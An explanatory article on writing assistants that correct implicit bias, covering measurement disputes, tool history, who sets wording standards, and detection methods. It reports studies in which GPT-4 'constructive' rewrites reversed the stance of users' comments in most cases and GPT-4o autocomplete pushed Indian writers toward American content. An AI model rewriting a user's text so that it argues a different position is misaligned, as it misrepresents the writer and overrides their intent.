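# Writing assistants that correct implicit bias: how they work, what they change, and who decides

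## What these assistants do and what implicit bias means

A writing assistant is software that comments on or changes a text while someone is writing it. Spelling and grammar checkers are the familiar kind. Some assistants also deal with wording that carries a stereotype the writer may not have noticed. They mark it, offer a replacement, or suggest different words before the writer has chosen any. Researchers and companies have proposed these assistants for hiring memos, performance reviews, office mail, and fiction.

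An assistant that corrects implicit bias has to catch the difference between "She daydreams about being a doctor" and "He pursues his dream of being a doctor". *PowerTransformer* (Ma, Sap and colleagues, 2020) uses this pair to illustrate how stories tend to portray women as passive and men as active. The difference is in the verb, since someone who pursues a dream is doing something about it. A spelling or grammar checker would find no error in either sentence, and a checker for slurs or outdated terms would not flag "daydreams". The content is unobjectionable too, because some women do daydream about being doctors and a writer may say so. One such sentence proves nothing about its author, but the pattern shows up across many sentences. *Controllable Debiasing*, the researchers' project page, reports that the film scripts they had analysed earlier gave female characters significantly less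 power and agency than male ones.

### The basic terms

A stereotype is a belief or association that ties a trait to a group, and so to its members. Stereotyped framing is wording that describes a person through traits people expect of that person's group, even if no word is offensive. Examples include the daydreaming sentence and a reference letter that praises a female analyst for her kindness but doesn't mention her analysis.

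Psychologists place most stereotypes on two dimensions, warmth (friendliness) and competence (ability). A hiring experiment that the University of Chicago described in 2026 used phrases about both. "Warm and friendly" and "supportive in group settings" describe warmth, while "analytical and logical approach" and "confidence in financial math" describe competence. This kind of framing is hard to notice in large part because all four phrases are compliments, but the competence phrases are more useful to someone applying for a job as a financial analyst.

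Agency is the degree to which a text shows a person acting and deciding rather than being passive. Writers convey it mostly through verbs. Ma and colleagues contrast "Ana strutted" with "Ana wandered", which makes Ana seem aimless. Agency differs from competence. "She received the prize" and "she won the prize" imply the same ability, but only the second shows her doing something.

Implicit bias is an association or evaluation about a social group that affects a person's judgement without the person intending or noticing it, though researchers' definitions differ. Gawronski, Ledgerwood and Eastwick (2022), in *Implicit Bias ≠ Bias on Implicit Measures*, define it as an unconscious effect of "social category cues", such as a name that signals gender or race, on how someone behaves. Under their definition, a claim of implicit bias requires evidence that the cue influenced the behaviour and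 that the person was unaware of the influence. They also treat the bias as behaviour that needs explaining, not as something inside people that explains their behaviour. Otherwise the reasoning is circular, as when someone says a manager passed over a woman because of implicit bias, and the proof of the bias is that the manager passed her over.

*The Implicit Association Test* (Ratliff and Smith, 2024) uses a less demanding definition of implicit bias, the "unintentional impact of social group information on behavior". An unintentional effect can still be a noticed one, since a person may notice that a name colours an impression and still fail to stop it. This matters for writing assistants because pointing out a word helps a writer who had not noticed it, but a writer who noticed it and could not think of a better one needs a suggested alternative.

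### What is in dispute about measuring it

Most of what the public has heard about implicit bias comes from one instrument, the Implicit Association Test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* (2015) describes the version on gender and careers. The person sorts words that appear on a screen, such as "Michelle" or "Business", to the left or the right as fast as possible. In one round, "female" shares a side with "family" and "male" with "career". Another round swaps the pairings. The score compares speed and errors between the rounds, and most people are faster and more accurate when the pairings match the stereotype. One review of more than 700,000 people who took a version on race found that over 70% of the white participants more easily paired black faces with negative words and white faces with positive ones.

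The finding that people on average produce this pattern is about as well replicated as any in recent psychology, but researchers disagree about what it means. Gawronski and colleagues point out that people taking the test usually notice themselves slowing down in the mismatched round, so they are not unaware of whatever the score captures. A study of 115,601 people, summarised in Case Western Reserve University's *Researchers of the Department of Psychological Sciences challenge the mechanism*, found that scores partly reflect caution, or how much speed a person gives up to avoid mistakes. *The individual-level precision of implicit measures* (2025) compared six such tests and found a wide margin of error around one person's score on all of them, so it is unsafe to tell someone "you are biased" because of a result. In *Self-reports are better measurement instruments than implicit measures*,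 Corneille and Gawronski (2024) favour asking people directly in most cases. Morehouse and Banaji (2024), however, defend the test's validity in *The Science of Implicit Race Bias* with evidence from child development, neuroscience and computer science.

Pooled estimates of the correlation between implicit bias scores and behaviour run from about 0.14 to 0.37, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which notes that American college entrance scores correlate with first-year grades at about 0.24. *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (Axt, Connor and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer adversarial collaboration, a study designed jointly by researchers who disagree with one another. The 2,114 White American participants completed self-report questionnaires, indirect tests and several laboratory tasks in which they could discriminate.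 Self-reported attitudes explained about 45% of the variation in discrimination. The indirect tests explained about a further 2.5%, so in this sample they picked up something that the questionnaires missed, but not much.

Retraining that changes people's scores on implicit tests may not change their behaviour. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) pooled 492 studies, most of them on relations between social groups, with 87,418 participants in total. Compared with a neutral procedure, procedures that directly weakened an association moved implicit scores by 0.23 standard deviations, a small effect, and behaviour by 0.10, a trivial one. Where behaviour did change, the change in test scores did not account for it. Six procedures that made people feel threatened shifted behaviour by 0.39 standard deviations but left implicit scores roughly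 unchanged.

These numbers are strong evidence against quick fixes but weaker evidence about slow ones. In 82% of the samples, all the participants were university students. 84% of the samples had a single session with a test only at the end, and just 3% had intensive treatment over several sessions. Only about one sample in six included a measure of behaviour. Forscher and colleagues acknowledge that weak measurement could have hidden a causal link. A tool that someone uses every working day for years is a different sort of treatment, and the meta-analysis cannot establish its effects.

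### Three targets: the text, the writer, the decision

Much of this dispute is irrelevant to some writing assistants. An editor can change "fireman" to "firefighter" without a theory of the author's unconscious. The dispute's relevance depends on whether the designer is trying to change the text, the writer's beliefs, or the decision based on the text.

Changes to the text, the writer's beliefs and the hiring decision each need separate evidence. Comparing the wording before and after is enough to show a change in the text. To find out whether the writer's beliefs changed, researchers have to test the writer later, preferably with the assistant switched off. To find out whether the decision changed, they have to check who got the job and at what salary.

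Less biased wording is weak evidence that the writer's own bias has changed, because accepting a replacement takes one click and no thought. A person can type "firefighter" and still picture a man. Better wording does not guarantee a fairer decision either. A manager may choose the candidate before writing the justification, or the committee may skip the memo and look at the grades.

Changing people's beliefs does not guarantee fairer decisions, just as the meta-analysis found that changing associations does not guarantee a change in behaviour. Decisions can also change without any change in beliefs. For example, an employer who removes names from applications may hire different people. Even one evaluator's judgements of the same candidate can move in opposite directions. In the Chicago experiment, competence wording for a female candidate largely closed a salary gap, but the same evaluators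 became less likely to say they would enjoy working with her.

Product descriptions and research papers easily shift from one of these targets to another. Grammarly, which makes a widely used writing assistant, wrote in 2020 that its suggestions ask users to consider how their audience may be affected, and that replacing an outdated term can help users change their language in future. The replacement changes the text, but the effect on the writer's later language is only a hope. Ma and colleagues suggest that automatic rewriting could "help debunk gender roles", which is a claim about what readers and audiences believe. Their case study on film scripts, which they call a pilot, measured the agency of the rewritten sentences. It did not measure audience beliefs or whether women were better off.

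### How a correction travels from rule to reader

A correction starts from a standard, the rules or judgements an assistant uses to classify wording as biased. For the doctor sentence, the standard might be that a text should not give women less agency than men in the same position. To detect bias under that standard, the program has to identify that "daydreams" conveys little agency and that its subject is a woman.

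The assistant then produces replacement text, such as "She pursues her dream of being a doctor" for a sentence that said she daydreams about it. This raises the problem of meaning preservation, or how closely the new text keeps the original meaning. Here, the new sentence suggests that she has applied to medical school, which a woman who only daydreams has not done.

These assistants can show the user a flag, a rewrite or an autocomplete suggestion. A flag marks wording, with or without suggesting an alternative. A rewrite is a new version of a sentence the user has already written. An autocomplete suggestion is a phrase that the assistant offers while the user is still writing. If it describes a person with traits that people do not expect of that person's group, it is called a counter-stereotypical suggestion.

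After the assistant suggests wording, the writer accepts or rejects it, and may or may not think differently about the woman in the sentence. Someone else then reads the result, forms an impression, and perhaps acts on it.

A failure at any of these points can undo good work at the others. Good detection doesn't help if users find the flags irritating and switch them off, and a rewrite that everyone accepts may still misstate an applicant's record. Not every tool has all of these parts. A word list serves as both the standard and the detection method, and an autocomplete tool can work without detection because the writer has not yet written anything to check.

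### From word lists to language models

Checkers for biased wording have existed for more than forty years. *The UNIX™ Writer's Workbench Software* (Macdonald, 1983) describes a set of programs that analysed prose and suggested improvements. In August of that year, Rowley asked the readers of a Unix mailing list about the package's program for detecting sexist language, in *What does Writer's Workbench(tm) consider sexist?* (1983). Three days later, Rowley reported that, according to the replies, the program looked for gender-specific words such as "man" and "woman" and suggested replacements. Rowley thought it did not appear to have taken "an innovative path". *Grammatik* (1984), a notice in the journal *Online Review*, describes a rival package that searched for gender-specific usage, hackneyed phrases and long sentences.

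Later tools kept this approach. Microsoft added an option for gender-specific language to Word 2016, and in early 2020 it added checks for other kinds of bias, according to Office Watch, a site about Microsoft's office software. Microsoft's *New AI tools help writers be more clear, concise and inclusive* (2020) gives the example of replacing "fireman" with "firefighter". Grammarly's checker in the same year replaced "transgendered" with "transgender". It also took some account of context, accepting "queer" when writers used it of themselves but querying it when the sentence was about someone else. By 2021 a company named Writer was selling businesses a checker that they could adjust to their own style guides, and Axios' *An automated tool to police offensive language* reports that it could flag "blacklist". All of these examples concern a word or phrase that is suspect either in itself or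 when a particular person uses it.

In October 2020, Ma and colleagues proposed a different task, controllable debiasing, in which a program rewrites an inoffensive sentence to change how it portrays a character. They trained a language model, PowerTransformer, to do this by raising or lowering the character's agency. They imagined a writer working alongside it and warned against letting it rewrite a whole film without human supervision.

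General language models have since made specially trained ones unnecessary for everyday use. Anyone can paste a reference letter into a chatbot and ask for a version that describes the candidate's ability as fully as her kindness, or ask which sentences would read oddly if the candidate were a man.

Office software has changed less. In 2026 Word's bias checks still relied on named categories that users select. Ithaca College's *How to Use the Inclusive Language Check in Microsoft Office*, online in May 2026, lists nine settings, including age bias, ethnic slurs, gender-neutral pronouns and socioeconomic bias. Office Watch says these checks are off by default, and Microsoft's help page *Grammar settings*, as of August 2026, explains how users choose which issues Word highlights. A Microsoft advice page from the start of the year recommends ticking the inclusiveness box and gives the example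 of changing a lawyer's "his case" to "a case". A general language model would probably help more with the daydreaming sentence. It has no list of categories to tick, and what it flags as biased depends on its training and on how the user words the request.

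## Who decides what counts as biased wording

Google turned on "assistive writing" by default when it brought the feature to business users of Google Docs in 2022. It could suggest replacing "policemen" with "police officers", and "landlord" with "property owner" or "proprietor", according to The Register's *Google Docs AI powered inclusive writing auto correct now under fire*. The first suggestion makes sense because many police officers are women. The second is stranger. "Landlord" contains the word "lord", but tenants routinely use it for women, and someone drafting a lease may have good reason to keep it.

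Both suggestions apply a standard that the person drafting the lease did not help set. A standard can come from the company that sells the assistant, the employer that pays for it, a published style guide, the people the text describes, the state, or the writer. If it comes from none of these, it comes from the model's training. Usually several sources are involved. For example, a vendor may copy a style guide and an employer may then edit the copy.

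Most published standards are lists of terms. Framing is harder to set standards for, because putting a verb like "daydreams" on a list would not be useful. To call that verb biased, someone has to decide what the sentence should have said instead. The researchers made that decision in the Chicago hiring experiment reported in *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations* (Liu, Lee and Bai, 2026). In the condition meant to counter the stereotype, their assistant compensated for it by offering competence phrases for the female candidate and neutral ones for the male candidate. An equally defensible standard would have been to describe the two candidates alike, by offering the same phrases for both.

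### Vendors, style guides and employers

A vendor's authority is mostly practical, because somebody has to write the list and the vendor has the staff to do it and customers who complain when it goes wrong. Grammarly says it has adjusted its suggestions several times in response to user feedback. Vendors also rely on outside authorities. Textio's *Avoiding harmful language in hiring content* lists the sources behind its checker for job advertisements and other hiring texts, including a guide to dehumanising words about immigrants, National Public Radio's team on race and culture, and dictionaries such as Merriam-Webster. A customer who disagrees with a flag can at least look up where it might have come from.

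Even careful vendors disagree about whether to flag slurs. Grammarly flags slurs against LGBTQIA+ people and suggests removing them, unless the community has reclaimed the word. Whole Whale's checker, the Inclusivity Tool, deliberately does not search for slurs, on the grounds that people who use them mean to insult. That makes sense for a tool aimed at unintended bias, but a user could easily take the absence of a flag as approval.

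Anyone can read and criticise dictionaries and style guides, but they go out of date. *Explain the Flag* (2026) describes a hate-speech tool that draws its English and Greek terms from Wiktionary, a volunteer-edited dictionary. Its developers would have liked to review every term by hand, but they used a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to filter them. They found that Wiktionary is not always up to date with recent changes in usage and often treats reclaimed words as derogatory, so they instructed the tool's language models to be careful when members of the affected group use such a word. Volunteers, a model and the developers therefore all shaped the standard, and it is difficult to say which of them was responsible for a particular flag.

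A general standard can also be wrong for a specialist. Bunk's *Freedom seeker not runaway slave* reports that Elise A. Mitchell, a historian of slavery, noticed Grammarly suggesting "enslaved person" for "slave", "enslaver" for "slaveowner", and "freedom seeker" for "fugitive slave" or "runaway slave". One argument for "enslaved person" is that it presents slavery as something people did to someone. "Freedom seeker" goes further by supplying a motive, and a historian may not know why a particular person ran. A historian writing about the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 also needs the term "fugitive slave" to explain how the law classified people. The suggestion might suit a museum label, but the vendor applies the same rule to a scholarly monograph.

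Employers have a stronger claim than vendors to decide what counts as biased wording, at least in text that goes out under their name. Newspapers have long used style books to tell reporters which words to use. May Habib, the head of Writer, told Axios that the company sees its product as the "single source of truth" for language a business has approved. The product can also flag "Is that the best you can do?" as passive-aggressive, which concerns manners rather than stereotypes. An employer that can add "blacklist" to the rules can also add words that merely embarrass the company, and staff may not be able to tell which rules are about bias.

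An employer's rule can cause problems even when few people object to its aim. 18F (2022), a software office inside the US government, described a chat bot that replied publicly whenever a colleague wrote "guys", which made some staff feel shamed. The bot also reacted to businesses and shows with "guy" in their names, and to conversations about the bot itself. Some of its suggested replacements depended on cultural references that not everyone understood. The office changed the bot in 2020. With software that monitors staff more widely, the constant monitoring could also cause stress and reduce job satisfaction, according to a critic in VentureBeat's *Fairwords claims to prevent workplace harassment with AI*.

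Some employers leave the decision to the people being written about. Utrecht University's *Inclusive language in writing* asks staff to treat people according to their individual wishes and needs. Software can't apply that advice from a list, because two people in the same group may want different things.

### The people described

The people described in a text are affected by the description, and they often know things about it that outsiders don't. *Championing inclusive language* (2025), a guide by the consultancy TetraLogical, recommends "Deaf person" with a capital D for members of the Deaf community. A hearing writer who relied on tact alone would probably guess wrong, and might choose "hearing impaired" because it seems more polite than "deaf".

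Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026), in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, asked disabled people to judge whether stories contained subtle ableism, meaning wording that pities, patronises or limits disabled people without using a slur. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote seven short stories, each about someone with a particular kind of disability doing a job or a task. Three people with that disability reviewed each story, and the researchers kept generating new versions until at least two of the three agreed that it contained ableism.

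In the first study, 110 disabled people each read the story about their own kind of disability, sentence by sentence. When they thought a sentence might be ableist, they copied the relevant words, explained the problem and rewrote the sentence. They produced 276 annotations, 210 on sentences and 66 on whole stories. In five of the seven groups, more than half the readers thought the whole story was ableist.

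They agreed much less about which sentences were to blame. Smith and colleagues measured this with Fleiss' kappa, which shows how far agreement among several people exceeds chance, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning complete agreement. The values ranged from 0.175 for the story about reduced mobility to 0.396 for the one about intellectual or learning disabilities. This is usually labeled slight to fair agreement, which is low for stories the researchers had selected because they contained ableism. Smith and colleagues treat the disagreement as a finding about the communities. They are probably right, although crowdsourced annotators often disagree about simpler things too.

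One of the stories is about Emily, who is blind and makes herself a cup of coffee. As the smell fills the room, she feels "a sense of accomplishment". A third of the participants in the second study labelled that sentence ableist, because it praises her for something ordinary and suggests low expectations of a blind person's life. Whether an assistant flags the sentence or leaves it alone, it will contradict many of the people whose judgement it is meant to reflect.

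For the second study, the researchers merged the annotations on each story into one "human" version, and GPT-4o separately annotated the same stories. Just over 100 other disabled people then rated both versions, believing an AI had written both. They agreed with about 72% of the judgements in both versions. When asked to choose, 43.9% preferred the AI's version, 23.4% preferred the human one, and 32.7% had no preference. Participants liked the AI's plain and consistent explanations. Some found the human version wordy and said its corrections didn't match its explanations. Others valued the human version because it drew on experience, and found the AI's tone sterile.

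GPT-4o wrote the first drafts of the explanations and corrections in the "human" version, and the researchers then edited these against what the annotators had written. They settled disagreements by including everything, which may be why the result was long and inconsistent. Participants were therefore comparing one model's tidy answer with a document that combined the annotators' views, so the comparison doesn't show that disabled people prefer a machine's judgement of ableism to their own. The sentence-by-sentence ratings, where the two versions came out level, are a better guide to whose judgement participants shared.

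The participants were also unusual in that all had a university degree and some training in diversity or disability. The researchers showed them a definition of subtle ableism built from existing style guides, and people with that background are more likely than disabled people in general to accept the guides' standard. GPT-4o is also several generations old. A current model would probably write better explanations, but no improvement in the model would make the readers of Emily's story agree.

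The phrase "a talented software engineer with autism" shows how standards for biased wording can conflict. In the human annotation, participants objected to "with autism" because it didn't match the community's preference, which for many autistic people is "autistic engineer". But Whole Whale's checker has a category for wording that identifies people by their condition rather than their personhood, which would include "autistic engineer". Some autistic people would agree with that rule. The participants' objections may not reflect a majority view, because the annotation included any phrase that at least two people in a group of 15 to 18 objected to for a similar reason. One participant from the autism group wrote that people who aren't autistic should not be making these rules. Another, from the Deaf group, objected to forcing anyone to use one set of "acceptable" terms. A writer describing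 a real colleague could ask which term that person prefers.

The speaker's identity also matters for reclaimed words, which are insults that members of the targeted group have taken up as terms of pride or affection. USC Viterbi's *Flagged for Being Queer* (2024) describes work by a researcher named Dorn, who found that language models tend to flag these words even in harmless uses, so queer writers' own vocabulary is marked as harmful. VentureBeat cites audits that found the opposite error, in which automated systems struggled to recognise hate speech that used words such as "queer".

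*Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how language models judge slurs, used one prompt that asked only whether a slur was reclaimed or derogatory. A longer prompt defined the terms, told the model to assume that the writer belonged to the community in question, and noted that members can say derogatory things to each other. An ordinary writing assistant doesn't have this information about the person typing, and many people would not want to give it. Even if it did, there would be no single community view to apply. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), by researchers from communities that have reclaimed the slurs they study, says in its full title that automated moderation fails to capture "heterogeneous attitudes" towards reclaimed language.

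### The model's own training

A general language model applies a standard even if nobody has written one, because its training has made some words and opinions more likely than others to appear in its suggestions. This bias can be hard to see because each suggestion looks reasonable by itself.

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) studied how autocomplete suggestions affected the writing of 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Each person wrote short texts in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and a request to a boss for two weeks' leave. Some wrote alone and others with suggestions from GPT-4o. The researchers did not instruct the model to favour American content, but its first suggestion to Indian participants was always pizza or sushi for the food question and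 Christmas for the festival question.

With suggestions, the Indian and American texts became more alike. The average similarity between an Indian and an American text on the same topic rose from 0.48 to 0.54, where 1 means practically identical in content and style. A program trained to tell which country a writer came from was right 90.6% of the time on texts written without AI suggestions and 83.5% on texts written with them. On the emails alone, which mention no national dishes or holidays, its accuracy dropped from 82.9% to 60%. Better grammar does not seem to explain the change, because errors fell by similar amounts in both countries.

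People who wrote about Diwali without AI mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. With AI, the accounts leaned towards sweets, presents and family gatherings, which are part of Diwali but also of many other festivals. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that Indian writing moved towards American style more than the reverse. The evidence for that direction is weaker than the evidence that the two styles converged, since both one-sided effects were small and only 24 Indians wrote without AI. The model did switch to Indian suggestions once a writer had typed enough Indian context, but Indian writers had to supply that context to move it from its default. An assistant built on such a model to remove stereotypes has the same default, and might replace an unfamiliar description with a bland one and treat the change as an improvement.

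Values can shift in the same way as style. Shahid, Zhang and Vashistha (2025), in *LLMs Homogenize Values in Constructive Arguments on Value-Laden Topics*, worked with 347 people from India and the United States. Some wrote comments for online threads about same-sex marriage or Islam, and GPT-4 rewrote the comments to make them "constructive". For most of the rewrites, the researchers used the participants' own description of constructive comments as respectful, balanced and based on facts. They also told GPT-4 which side the writer was on.

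Across 218 pairs of originals and rewrites, the share of value-expressing passages that appealed to equality and tolerance rose from 33% in the originals to 45% in the rewrites. The share expressing concern for other people's welfare rose from 10% to 19%, while the share appealing to security and social order fell from 16% to 10%. The largest changes were in comments by opponents of same-sex marriage, where appeals to tradition dropped from 27% to 8%. Comments from supporters of same-sex marriage or of Islam showed no significant change.

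Shahid and colleagues found that changing the values in opponents' comments moved the comments' stance towards neutrality or support in 89% of cases. One Indian participant wrote that marriage is for having children and that legalising gay marriage would harm the country's heritage. The assistant turned this into a courteous argument for the other side, saying that many heterosexual couples have no children and that legalisation wouldn't necessarily affect India's culture.

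Other participants read pairs of comments by people from their own country who shared their stance on same-sex marriage, and chose the version closer to their values. American supporters picked the rewrite 68% of the time, while American opponents picked the original 57% of the time. Indian opponents picked the original only 52.5% of the time, less than one might expect given how often the rewrites had reversed a comment's stance. Some readers may have chosen the rewrite because it was better written.

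National culture explains less of this than talk of Western models suggests. Indian writers appealed to tradition more often than Americans did, but on same-sex marriage this was because more of them opposed it. A model tuned for India would still have to favour some Indians' views over others'. The study covers two topics and one older model, and its prompt asked for constructive comments rather than unbiased ones. Removing a sweeping claim about Muslims may be what the user wanted, but the request "make this less biased" gives a model even more room to treat an opinion as bias.

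### The state

Governments can claim an authority that vendors lack, because voters can remove a government from office. Like any employer, they also have the right to decide how their officials write, and different governments have used that right to set opposing rules.

German is an example because its nouns for people usually have a masculine and a feminine form, such as "Lehrer" and "Lehrerin" for a teacher. The masculine plural traditionally covers everyone. Writers who object to that can name both forms or put a star inside the word, as in "Lehrer*innen". The city of Hanover adopted the star for its official writing in 2019. Since April 2024, Bavaria has barred the star and similar marks inside words from official correspondence, including that of schools and universities. It still allows writers to name both forms in full.

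*INCLUSIFY* (2022) surveys German tools that highlight masculine forms and suggest inclusive ones. It also mentions a browser extension, made for people who are tired of inclusive language, that changes inclusive words back into the generic masculine. Both kinds of tool work in much the same way, by finding one form and offering another. Which one is correcting a bias depends entirely on which wording is taken as the standard.

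In Argentina, Javier Milei's government announced in February 2024 that the national administration would stop using inclusive language, such as the ending "-e" in place of the masculine "-o" or feminine "-a". Like Bavaria's rule, this one applies to officials, not private citizens.

US federal policy has changed direction within a few years. In March 2025 the Trump administration closed the federal office whose bot flagged "guys". In July 2025 the president signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that can distort a model's answers, and lists "unconscious bias" among that ideology's concepts. The White House budget office followed with instructions for agencies in December 2025.

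The order governs federal purchasing, so a private company can still sell a bias checker to anyone else. Even for agencies, the order allows ideological judgements that the user has asked for or can readily see. That would seem to permit a check that an official switches on and whose rules are visible, but not a model that softens every draft without telling the user. Conservatives and progressives could both accept that distinction, although the order's own idea of what is neutral is as open to dispute as any vendor's.

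Laws also do little about the kind of bias that matters most here. Banning or requiring stars inside words doesn't affect whether a reference letter praises a woman's kindness but leaves out her analytical skill.

### The individual writer

Writers know what their sentences are for and have to answer for them, and some products largely let them decide what counts as biased wording. The Florida Bar, in advice to its lawyers, describes Word's optional categories this way.

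Letting writers choose which kinds of bias to check for works best for those who already suspect a problem. Implicit bias involves associations people don't know they have, so they can't easily select the relevant category. A manager who has never wondered about age bias will not tick the box for it. A default setting reaches these writers too, but someone else has chosen it for them, and whether that is acceptable is a question about the writer's autonomy.

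### Four positions and three phrases

People often disagree about what these assistants should correct. One position is that they should correct only inaccuracies. Its appeal is that accuracy does not depend on anyone's politics, so a conservative and a progressive can check the same fact. But this standard is little help with a reference letter whose compliments are all true and all about the candidate's warmth.

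Another position is that the people described should decide, because they know a word's history and bear its effects. The ableism studies partly support this, since outsiders miss a good deal, but they also show that the people described may agree on little. A third position leaves the decision to the writer and treats the assistant as a source of information. Grammarly takes this position, saying that it does not want to force anyone to write a certain way.

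The fourth position rejects these tools altogether. The Post Millennial's *Microsoft Word just got woke with its new social justice plugin* argues that honest communication requires people to use their own words, and that software offering an amalgam of other users' words will produce ideas that are no longer the writer's. It is hard to call an optional check speech policing when lawyers can tick or ignore it. The worry about losing one's own words is better founded, and the best evidence for it is the Diwali essays and the reversed comments on marriage, both from researchers with quite different politics. Anyone who holds this position consistently should also dislike Bavaria's rule and the German browser extension, since those prescribe words too.

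"Policeman" is the easiest case. If the officer was a man, the word is accurate, and an assistant that corrects only errors should leave it alone. In "every policeman must pass a fitness test", the word is inaccurate wherever women serve. Someone who defers to the people described would reach much the same result by considering female officers, and might prefer "police officer" throughout. Leaving the choice to the writer does little harm here, because "police officer" is familiar and means the same thing. Someone who opposes such assistants altogether would still ask why software should raise the matter, which is a fair question when the sentence is about one man.

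The positions disagree about "wheelchair-bound". TetraLogical rejects the phrase because it implies discomfort and hopelessness, and suggests "wheelchair-user" instead. The phrase is also somewhat inaccurate, since many people who use wheelchairs can stand or walk a little, and the chair lets them get about. A defender could reply that nobody takes "bound" literally. For those who defer to the people described, a flag is clearly right in a news report and wrong when a man uses the phrase about himself. A novelist might want a character who pities her neighbour to use it, and participants in the ableism study gave a similar warning about fiction. The case against any flag is weaker than for "policeman", because in a news report the replacement removes the pity without losing any facts.

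A checker might well suggest replacing "maternity leave" with "parental leave", but unlike replacing "policeman", this can change which leave the text describes. The change would correct an error in a company policy that gives the same leave to every new parent. In Britain, though, maternity leave and shared parental leave are separate legal entitlements, so swapping the terms would misinform an employee about her rights. The preferences of the people described don't settle the choice, because some mothers want to keep the word "maternity" and some people who give birth do not call themselves mothers. Leaving the choice to the writer is safe only if the writer knows the law. This is the strongest example for critics of speech policing, because a writer who trusted the suggestion would say something false. To avoid that, the assistant would have to check who is entitled to the leave before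 suggesting another name for it.

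## How biased wording is detected

Programs commonly detect biased wording in four ways. A program can look words up in a list, look up what each verb implies about the person doing the action, measure how close a text is to a trait in a numerical space, or ask a language model whether the wording is biased. Liu and colleagues used all but the verb lookup on the memos from their hiring experiment, in which participants assessed a woman called Jennifer and a man called John.

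### Word lists

A word-list tool searches a text for each listed term in its various forms and returns the matches. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (2026) uses a list of 251 stigmatising terms about patients. Its search ignores capitalisation, allows for different word endings, and matches a longer expression only when its words are adjacent. The output can be a flag on each match or a rate for the whole text. Liu and colleagues divided the number of competence words in a memo by its total word count. Competence suggestions raised this rate by 0.03 compared with neutral suggestions, which is between four and five extra competence words in a 150-word memo.

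Searches for listed words typically go wrong by matching a word used in a different sense. Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*, measured how often this happens in hospital notes. They started with 55 words that clinical experts had rated as stigmatising or as flattering to patients, and searched about 225,000 notes on births at a New York hospital. Clinicians then read a random sample of 1,015 passages containing one of the words, and judged 54% of them neutral. In a smaller sample from a Boston hospital, 60% were neutral. For example, "difficult" was neutral in "difficult extraction", which described a birth, but stigmatising in "difficult historian", which is medical jargon for a patient who gives a poor account of the illness. "Happy" was neutral in "happy to cover regional analgesia" because it described a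 doctor.

Wikipedia has the same problem with "peacock" words, which promote the subject of an article. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, the site where Wikipedia's software developers track their work, 56% of new-content edits by newcomers and junior contributors contain at least one such word, but other volunteers reverted only 22% of the edits with peacock words that newer volunteers published. A checker that flagged every peacock word would interrupt more than half of these contributors' new-content edits, even though other editors let most edits with such words stand.

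Lists also miss whatever nobody put on them, such as "daydreams".

### Verb lexicons

A verb lexicon lists verbs and records what each one implies about the people involved. Most later work uses the lexicon that Sap, Prasetio and colleagues built for *Connotation Frames of Power and Agency in Modern Films* (2017). Three crowdworkers labelled each verb, which was shown with placeholders, as in "X rescued Y", so that a man's or woman's name would not influence the answer. About 2,000 verbs got a label for agency and 1,700 for power, meaning the authority one party has over the other. "Implore" implies that the person addressing a tribunal has less power than the tribunal, while "demand" implies that the person has more. "Wait" implies low agency.

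To score a text, a program first parses it to find the subject of each verb. It then assigns each person to a group, using first names and words such as "duchess", looks up the verbs, and adds up their labels. Suppose high-agency verbs count +1 and low-agency verbs −1. If "assess" is high and both "wait" and "accept" are low, a woman who assesses an offer, waits a week and accepts it scores −1. But waiting may have got her a better offer, and a fixed score for "wait" can't reflect that.

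Sap and colleagues applied the lexicon to 772 film scripts with about 21,000 characters, roughly a third of them women. Female characters scored lower on power and agency, even after the researchers controlled for how many words each character had.

The labels are rough, since two crowdworkers gave a verb the same agency label only 51% of the time, though they seldom chose opposite ones. Such errors matter less in an average over thousands of characters than in a flag on one sentence. Parsing adds more errors. *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* (2020) describes a passage that wrongly scored as giving gay people high agency because the word "homosexual" appeared in "homosexual relationships", the subject of "violate". *Contextual Affective Analysis* (2019) addresses a different weakness by replacing a verb's fixed score with one that depends on the surrounding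 words, so "push" can score differently in "pushed him to apply for promotion" and "pushed him downstairs".

### Embedding scores

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a word or text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Each list works like a set of coordinates, so a text becomes an arrow pointing in some direction. A trait gets a direction as well, usually the average of the embeddings of typical adjectives. The score is the cosine of the angle between the text vector t and the trait direction d:

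cos(t, d) = (t · d) / (‖t‖ ‖d‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results. The bottom multiplies their lengths. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses three invented ones. The warmth direction is (2, 1, 2) and the competence direction is (1, 2, 2), each with length 3. A sentence about Jennifer has the vector (3, 0, 4), with length 5. Its cosine with warmth is (6 + 0 + 8) / (5 × 3) = 14/15, or about 0.93. Its cosine with competence is (3 + 0 + 8) / 15 = 11/15, or about 0.73. The net score, warmth minus competence, is 0.20. A sentence about John with the vector (0, 3, 4) has a cosine of 11/15 with warmth and 14/15 with competence, so its net score is −0.20.

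Liu and colleagues calculated a net score like this for every memo, using adjectives such as "empathetic" for warmth and "analytical" for competence. Compared with neutral suggestions, competence suggestions lowered the average score by 0.012 and warmth suggestions raised it by 0.012. Both shifts were statistically clear but tiny on a scale from −1 to 1. Shifts this small can be detected by comparing a few hundred memos with a few hundred others, but no sensible threshold would let a writing assistant use them to flag a single sentence.

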